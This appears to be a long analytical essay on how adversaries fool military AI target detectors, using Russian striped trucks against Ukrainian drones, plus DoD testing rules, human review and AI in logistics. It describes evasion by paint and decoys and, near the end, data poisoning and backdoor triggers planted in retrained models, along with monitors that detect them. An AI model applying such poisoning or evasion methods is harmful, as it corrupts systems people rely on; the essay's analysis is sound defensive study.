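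Stripes also depend less on any particular model than computed patterns do. A computed pattern exploits the weights of the detector it was made for and may fail on another, which is why choosing detectors at random can help an army. Stripes exploit a gap in the training pictures. If an army trained all its detectors on pictures of plain green trucks, they all have that gap, and choosing among them at random helps little.

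The choice of paint shows that somebody thought the possible benefit was worth the price, but it is weak evidence about computed patches. It fits the RAND study's conclusion that simpler methods are often cheaper and more practical than adversarial attacks. It would fit equally well if Russia had no copy of the model, or if truck crews were improvising without specialists.

### What the stripes cost the crew

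Black and white stripes on a forest road are much easier for a person to see than dark green. Human operators still steer most combat drones remotely, according to Infobae's Spanish version of a July 2026 article from The Economist, so this visibility is a serious drawback. Some Ukrainian FPV drones now trail a fiber-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt, so their pilots can keep control until impact. The War Zone concludes that such paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera.

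Paint also does little against a thermal camera, which records heat from the engine and body rather than color. In *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (Modern Ghana, 2026), reprinted from France 24, Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, says that the stripes would offer very little protection if drones search mainly by heat. In the same article, Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London allows for an exception if the paint itself reduces the heat signature or if crews combine it with thermal camouflage.

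The stripes may help at only one stage of the attack. They could keep the Hornet's software from flagging a truck, so that an operator watching several drones overlooks it. Once the operator has selected the truck, the drone only has to track it from one video frame to the next, without identifying it. Strong contrast with the road may make tracking easier.

Stripes can also make a truck easier to recognize. The War Zone notes that nothing else on the battlefield looks like a striped truck, so Ukraine could train drones to hunt for the stripes. Marijan warns that a model trained too heavily on one pattern may start flagging similar patterns, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. RFE/RL reports that civilians use the same roads as the trucks.

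### What it would take to measure an effect

Tochnyi's count of 130 strikes can't show whether the stripes work, because it leaves out the trucks that drones flew past and because the stripes appeared only at the end of that month.

Ukraine is in a better position to find out whether the stripes work, provided it stores its drones' video. People could watch the recordings, mark every truck and check which ones the software had flagged. If the software flags 80% of plain trucks and 50% of striped ones, a sample of about 40 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

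Russia would have a much harder time telling whether the paint works, because it learns only which trucks were hit. When a striped truck comes home safely, its crew cannot tell whether the paint worked or no drone was nearby. Suppose drones hit plain trucks on 2% of trips and striped ones on 1%. The paint would then halve losses, but showing this with the same confidence would take about 2,300 trips by each kind of truck. The comparison would also be misleading if crews tended to paint the trucks that drive on the most dangerous roads.

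### The update race

Suppose crews switch to a new pattern every $P$ days, and each new pattern works until the detector recovers $R$ days later. If $R$ is smaller than $P$, then

$$\text{share of time the pattern works} = \frac{R}{P}$$

If $R \ge P$, the detector never catches up. With $R = 14$ and $P = 60$, the pattern works 23% of the time.

The recovery time is the time it takes to notice the problem, develop a fix and deploy it. Zhang and colleagues at RAND estimated these times for military AI in general, using electronic warfare in the Second World War as their model. There, it mattered how quickly each side recognized that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrew it and fielded a replacement. For AI, they expect developing a fix to take days to weeks, and deploying it to take hours if it is only a software update, or weeks if people have to learn new procedures. They give no figure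 for noticing the problem, which they call "highly variable" because it depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, and statistical alerts.

A recovery time of 14 days might consist of three days to notice the pattern, ten to retrain and one to deploy. If noticing takes 30 days, $R$ rises to 41, and the pattern works 68% of the time. Retraining in five days instead of ten would reduce that only to 60%.

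| Recovery time $R$ | New pattern every 30 days | Every 60 days | Every 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 23% | 12% | 4% |
| 14 days | 47% | 23% | 8% |
| 41 days | 100% | 68% | 23% |
| 180 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row reflects Moore's worry in 2024 that an army could spend six months training its model on tires, only for the enemy to put something else on the wings the next day. She proposed letting soldiers in the field label new pictures themselves and send them for retraining. The tires, however, were still on Russian planes 21 months after they first appeared, so even a detector that took six months to recover would have had trouble with them for only about 28% of that period.

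The formula also overstates the protection from repainting, because it assumes that every truck is repainted on the same night. Suppose instead that repainting the fleet takes 30 days at a steady pace, and the detector recovers 14 days after the first repainted truck appears. By then, fewer than half of the trucks have the new pattern, and the average truck has been protected for about three of the 60 days, or 5% of the time instead of 23%. To get the full benefit, crews have to keep a new pattern hidden until the whole fleet is ready.

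They could also give every truck a different pattern. The detector would then have to learn to recognize oddly painted trucks in general, and it is uncertain how well retraining would teach it to do so. In the patch benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, retraining on a larger collection greatly helped one filter against a pattern that was not in its training data but barely helped another.

### Why noticing is the weak step

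When the software misses a truck, the miss doesn't show on the screen or in the system's records, so the defender can discover it only by looking at footage in which the software found nothing.

How long that takes depends on how much footage people check. Suppose the software misses five striped trucks a day and analysts review a random 2% of the video. They will find one missed truck every ten days on average, or one every two days if they review 10%. A statistical alert, such as one triggered by a sharp drop in the number of trucks flagged per flight, could be faster. But that number also drops when the enemy moves its convoys to another road or drives at night, so somebody still has to look at the video.

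The stripes were easy to notice because photographs of them were circulating on social media within days. A computed pattern that people mistook for mud or ordinary camouflage might go unnoticed for months, which could be the best reason for an army to make the extra effort of computing one.

Developing the fix may have been the slowest step. Humphreys estimates that a detector would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which the painters could change the scheme and start the cycle again. In the first weeks there were probably too few such trucks to photograph. The War Zone notes that developers can also train detectors in simulation, so Ukraine could have added stripes to computer models of trucks. RAND's radar experiment, in which retraining restored nearly all of a detector's score, also used simulated changes.

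Brave1's spokesman told The Economist that Ukraine is adapting faster than Russia. The claim is plausible if it means that $R$ is smaller than $P$, but Brave1 has published neither number and has an interest in discouraging Russia from painting its trucks.

### From stripes to mannequins

Later reports suggest that Russia has continued to experiment. In August 2026, an adviser to the mayor of Mariupol reported that some Russian military trucks were now orange instead of the usual blue. He said this might be an attempt to confuse AI, or the army might have run out of blue paint (TSN, *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір*). The same month, a Russian cargo ship appeared in Istanbul with a dazzle pattern (UNIAN, *Росія почала наносити на судна "безглуздий" деформуючий камуфляж*). Photos published in September show small warships of the Baltic Fleet with building facades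 painted on their hulls. Centrum.cz's *Ruská Baltská flotila maskuje lodě jako „domy s okny“* (2026) notes that nobody has verified the effect in combat.

These changes can't be used to estimate $P$, because they involve different vehicles and ships, and some may have nothing to do with drones. The second truck pattern appeared within days of the first, but it may have been a different unit's idea rather than a response to retraining.

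The newest report, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (November 2026), describes pickup trucks along supply roads with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns. They imitate the mobile teams that Russia uses to shoot down drones. Russian military bloggers report that Ukraine is using Hornet-2 drones, which can identify targets by themselves. UNN thinks the mannequins are probably meant to fool such drones, but says there is no reliable data on whether they work. Unlike stripes, a convincing mannequin can fool the human operator as well as the software, so having a person approve each strike gives less protection. Mannequins are also easier for the defender to notice, since a drone that gets close enough to hit one may first send back a clear picture of it.

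## Which tasks militaries give to AI that can be fooled

Ukraine can choose what its software does with a picture of a Russian truck, even though Russia controls how the truck looks. The software can attack on its own, suggest targets to a person, or do other work, such as ordering spare parts. Some analysts want armies to keep AI out of tasks that an opponent can easily disrupt. Others would use it for those tasks anyway and repair it faster than the opponent adapts. The choice depends largely on how much harm a mistake would cause and how soon somebody would notice it.

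### The case for restriction

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 Belfer Center report by Marcus Comiter, proposes an "AI suitability test" for organizations to run before building a system. The organization would consider how much value the system would add, how easily an opponent could attack it, what damage an attack would do, what would be lost without it, and whether good alternatives exist that don't use AI. The answers would determine how much AI to use, from full autonomy down to none.

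A system can pass this test even if it is easy to fool. A social network's filter for extremist posts is vulnerable, but at worst an attack leaves the network no worse off than if it had no filter, and nothing else can check so many posts. The report expresses more doubt about software that identifies enemy aircraft from their radar signatures. Even if an army guards its training data perfectly, the enemy can collect nearly the same data because it owns the aircraft. It can then train a substitute model and look for attacks that also work on the army's model. Russia could likewise use pictures of its own trucks to develop attacks on software that identifies them.

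The test has no rule for weighing the five answers, though, so a general who believes their side would lose the war without AI can let the fourth answer override the second and third.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, give a more general reason for caution. They see machine learning as a cheap way to make predictions, which includes recognizing a truck in a picture. A decision also requires judgment about which outcomes matter and how much. Businesses often have good data and clear goals, but in war either may be missing. An earlier essay by the same two authors, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military tasks this way:

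| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Automation works well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

An opponent can move a task from one category to another. Ukraine has plenty of video of plain Russian trucks but had almost none of striped ones when they first appeared, so painting stripes on trucks was enough to turn a task with plentiful data into one with sparse data. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a savvy adversary will try to change the problem.

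An army could decide more precisely which tasks to give AI if it knew how well its models would perform. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the US Department of Defense lacks tools to predict the accuracy and robustness of its algorithms, which endangers both military effectiveness and compliance with the law of war. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* likewise finds that proper benchmarking studies are rare in national security and proposes a shared set of tests. Both support better measurement more than a permanent restriction on AI's tasks, since testing might show that some detectors are good enough. DARPA's SABER program should supply a few of the missing measurements.

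### The precedent of radar and jamming

Armed forces have long used equipment that they knew an opponent could defeat. Zhang and colleagues at RAND based their model of updating on electronic warfare in the Second World War. They argue that no system is invulnerable and that both sides will probably fail often during a war.

Britain and Germany both kept using radar during the Second World War, although each could disrupt the other's for months at a time. In July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped clouds of foil strips that filled German radar screens with false echoes. Germany then introduced a night-fighter radar with a longer wavelength, which those strips barely affected. In July 1944, a German crew landed in England by mistake with the new radar on board, and the British learned how to jam it too.

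A software team can sometimes react much faster than a radar manufacturer. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* describes two engineers who supported an army unit in a war in 2022. They built a program that helped soldiers find camouflaged targets, then kept improving it as the soldiers told them what worked.

But jamming is easier to notice than an attack on AI. A German radar operator whose screen filled with echoes knew at once that something was wrong, whereas an analyst sees nothing unusual when the software misses a truck. An attacker may also save its best method. Britain held back the foil strips for more than a year because it feared that Germany would copy them. The Belfer Center report predicts that attackers will likewise save methods of fooling AI for when the stakes are very high, so the first sign of trouble may be the worst failure. A detector's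 good record over several quiet months is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the first day of an offensive.

Updating also takes time, and some wars are too short for it. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) revisits an argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on US missile defense. Parnas observed that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field. The US Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam people left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile defense system couldn't be repaired this way, because its war would last 30 to 90 minutes. It would also have to tell warheads from decoys without advance information about what either looked like, and the enemy could change some of their characteristics on the day of battle.

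Parnas's argument about hand-written code applies at least as well to trained models. Ukraine can lose sight of some trucks for two weeks and then retrain its model, but a missile defense crew can't wait that long to fix a model that fails to detect an incoming missile.

### How often the software has to be right

If a drone costs $c$ and its target is worth $V$, the drone pays for itself when its success rate reaches

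$$p^* = \frac{c}{V}$$

RFE/RL gives the Hornet's reported price as $6,000. Assuming a truck is worth $100,000, Hornets aimed at trucks break even if 6% of them hit, or about one in 17 flights.

That leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose Hornets destroy plain trucks on 40% of flights and trucks painted with stripes on 20%. Each destroyed truck then costs Ukraine $30,000 in drones instead of $15,000, which is still a bargain, so Ukraine has no reason to ground the drones. But if Ukraine has a fixed number of drones, the paint halves the number of trucks they destroy, so the Russian crews have good reason to use it.

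This calculation leaves out civilians hit by mistake, who use the same roads. Suppose a share $q$ of flights ends in such a strike, and a commander would give up military equipment worth $H$ to prevent one. The break-even rate becomes

$$p^* = \frac{c + qH}{V}$$

With $H$ at an assumed $2 million, the results are:

| Flights that hit civilians | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
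| 1 in 100 | 26% |
| 1 in 20 | The drone never breaks even |

The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, so no figures in the table could justify one. The table does show that an army can tolerate many missed trucks but very few strikes on the wrong target. That favors a high confidence threshold, even if more painted trucks escape.

Missile warning can tolerate almost no missed warheads or false alarms, because a single missed warhead could destroy a city and a false alarm could start a war. A system that makes one decision a minute and gives a false alarm once in a million decisions would still give one about every two years. A robust accuracy of 75%, the best figure for CIFAR-10 under the standard pixel limit, would be excellent for the Hornet but useless for missile warning. The enemy also designs the missiles, so it can choose their appearance and their decoys.

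### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), also covers semi-autonomous weapons. It requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, points out that the previous version used the stricter "ensure" instead of "provide sufficient confidence".

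The clause resembles researchers' standard for published defenses, which must withstand an attacker who knows about them. The phrase "realistic and practicable" works as a rough threat model that clearly includes paint, nets and decoys. It also includes a pattern computed from a full copy of the AI model if the enemy could capture a drone.

Read literally, the clause doesn't forbid a weapon that an opponent can fool. If testers expect a drone to hit 40% of plain trucks and 20% of striped ones, and it does, then it functions as anticipated. The directive therefore allows fielding an imperfect detector and updating it, provided the testers found the weakness first.

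The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which tells the director of operational testing to evaluate whether weapons under that office's oversight have met the standards for rigorous testing, "including potential adversary action". According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision of the directive added a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide officials through them, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Trained operators must also be able to readily understand the weapon's controls and displays, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

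The clause sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient confidence" and no minimum strength for the testers' attacks, so a weapon could comply only because those attacks were weak. This is a serious weakness in a field where most designers tested their own defenses and reported success, and outsiders then broke them.

The directive also applies to weapons, while much of the software that can be fooled is used earlier in the process. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Software that searches drone video and suggests targets could then need the same testing as the drone that strikes them.

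### Testing slows the repair

Retraining a detector produces a new model with new weaknesses, and that model needs testing too. Schmidt and Guertin (2025) describe the tension between the Pentagon's wish for fast updates and its testing process in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. They note that the Navy has shown that it can update combat software during a deployment.

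Testing each update lengthens the detector's recovery time. If the detector recovers in 14 days and crews repaint every 60, each new pattern works for 23% of the time. Adding 30 days of testing to every update raises that to 73%. Skipping the tests is risky because retraining can damage abilities the model already had, as it did with the hardened Go program. An army could reduce the delay by automatically running every new version on a fixed collection of test images. If this took two days, each pattern would work for 27% of the time.

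The directive may change soon. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that to keep pace with AI. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary what would protect American troops and allies if a hurried revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July. The 2023 wording appears to be the latest public version.

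### Speed and reliability in 2026

The Pentagon's other decisions of 2026 favor speed. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. An article in War on the Rocks, apparently about the same policy, warns that the military may authorize systems before anyone fully understands or secures them. It objects that the department now has a reason to prefer suppliers who set fewer limits, when it can't independently check what any of them deliver. The article also acknowledges that the policy ordered standardized testing methods, so the Pentagon hasn't dismissed assurance, but it has put adoption first and expects testing to catch up.

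Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power autonomous weapons, but the company did not reject such weapons on principle.

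In May, altered pictures fooled commercial models in tests that included Claude Opus 4.6, which lends some support to Amodei's argument. But those tests did not involve weapons, and a general model that answers questions about pictures differs from a small detector built to recognize Russian trucks. The argument is therefore a poor guide to the Hornet and applies more directly to software that helps a headquarters choose targets.

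The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. In June the Pentagon announced new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The article, which came from Bloomberg, also describes an April revision of US targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

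The official's account of the present is compatible with the doctrine, which describes the future. The Pentagon is fairly clearly moving toward what the doctrine describes. On December 2, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported near-term deadlines for a command that Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier. For now, the Pentagon's answer to worries about unreliable AI is that a person approves what the AI does.

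### Why human review misses the hidden truck

Human approval can be a safeguard. The Belfer Center report recommends a "middle lane" in which AI assists people without replacing them, to limit the effect of a successful attack. The Hornet roughly follows this model. A person identifies the target, which is the step that strange paint disrupts most, and the software tracks it, which has to continue even if jamming cuts the link.

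Human review protects against some kinds of error better than others. In RAND's scenario, people review only the objects that the AI has reported, so they can reject a decoy but never see a truck that the software missed.

Suppose 20 trucks are in an area, and the software finds 12 of them and raises 30 false alarms. An analyst checks everything it flagged, recognizes every real truck and rejects nine out of ten false alarms. Then the crews paint their trucks, and the software finds only four. The last two rows show what happens if the army lowers the software's confidence threshold for flagging something.

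| | Trucks found | Trucks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trucks, software alone | 12 | 8 | 30 |
| Plain trucks, after review | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Painted trucks, software alone | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| Painted trucks, after review | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| Painted trucks, lower threshold, software alone | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Painted trucks, lower threshold, after review | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Review removes most of the false alarms but doesn't recover any of the trucks the software missed. It can still help indirectly, because an army with people to sort out false alarms can set a lower threshold, and the software then misses fewer trucks. In the example, though, the analyst has to check 210 objects instead of 34 to find six more trucks.

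Decoys use up the analysts' time. If decoys raise the number of alerts to 500 and the analysts have time to check only 100, the analysts will see only about one in five of the real trucks the software found, so too many false alarms also lead to missed trucks. RAND warns that the army may eventually have to ignore the AI system, which would help the enemy as much as hiding every truck.

An operator who supervises several drones at once is also short of time. If five drones each flag an object every two minutes, the operator has an average of 24 seconds for each decision. A person who glances at a blurry truck for a few seconds may approve whatever the software suggests.

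Review can also help correct the model when someone notices a wrong identification. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, notes that operators can, at least in principle, verify a model's identification of a vehicle and retrain the model if it was wrong. It considers this harder for language models that analyze intelligence or help plan operations, since there may be no single object to check. But this kind of retraining mostly corrects false alarms, because those are the errors people find.

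Approval also comes before the last stretch of flight, and the scene can change before impact. A civilian car may pull up next to the truck, or a similar truck may cross in front of it and draw the tracker away. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete an attack within a time and area that match the operator's intentions, or to stop or request more input. Scharre notes that the 2023 text added the limit on area. A drone whose link the enemy has jammed can't request input, so it must stop if it can't meet those limits.

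### Whether logistics and maintenance stay uncontested

If AI in combat is this hard to protect, an army could use it mainly for supply and repairs. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* reports that AI already predicts maintenance problems on some Air Force platforms, and projects that it will identify supply-chain risks early. Goldfarb and Lindsay classify logistics as a task that automation handles well, because peacetime bureaucracy has given it orderly data and clear goals.

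A role is uncontested only as long as an opponent can't see the model's errors, can't influence them or gains nothing from them. The last condition fails as soon as a war starts, because an enemy gains from every grounded aircraft. Suppose an attacker makes the maintenance model of a 200-plane air force raise two extra false warnings a day, and each warning grounds a plane for three days. At any time, six planes, or 3% of the fleet, would be grounded unnecessarily.

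Limiting an attacker's influence over the model's inputs is the better protection. An attacker can't paint a misleading pattern on an engine inside an American hangar, but could still get into the network or corrupt the data or software before it arrives. The National Academies describe backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a model works normally until a chosen trigger appears. Testers can't try every possible trigger, so the National Academies recommend keeping attackers away from the data and running a separate monitor that checks the model's performance during use. Testers can then stage a backdoor attack to see whether the monitor detects it.

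In predictive maintenance, the mechanic who opens the engine can check the model's warnings. If the model warns of a worn part and the part is fine, the mechanic knows within hours. Engines that the model wrongly clears are a bigger problem, just like trucks that a detector misses. Regular inspections would catch many of them, but predictive maintenance is attractive partly because it lets an air force inspect less often. To keep this role safe, an air force has to give up part of the savings and continue to inspect some engines that the model classifies as healthy.

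An enemy can influence supply forecasts more easily, because its attacks create some of the data. Suppose a model forecasts ammunition needs from recent use. The enemy can mislead it without breaking into a computer, by attacking one sector hard for three days. The defenders there fire far more shells than usual, and the model sends the next convoys to that sector while the real offensive begins somewhere else. Armies have long used feints to mislead human quartermasters, but a person might suspect a feint, while a model trained on peacetime orders probably has no examples of one in its training data.

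Even so, these roles seem considerably safer than target recognition. An intruder who can reach the maintenance data can often do more harm by attacking the network directly, and the National Academies think such traditional threats often outweigh the new ones. Mistakes also take longer to do damage, so a quartermaster who notices shells piling up in the wrong place can redirect the next convoy.

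Data tampering is a greater danger to an army that keeps updating the detectors it fields. The National Academies warn that an attacker can manipulate what a model learns when its owner retrains it after deployment. According to the Belfer Center report, an enemy can do this without breaking into anything, because it controls the vehicles in the pictures. For example, Russian crews could put a white square on nearly every truck for two months. If Ukraine retrained its detector mostly on recent video, the detector might come to rely on the square, which the crews could remove the night before an offensive. The damage could also spread between military branches, which have good reason to share datasets because they are expensive. Ukraine could protect itself by keeping older pictures in the training set and testing every new version on trucks without the square, but it would first have to recognize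 that the square could be a problem.
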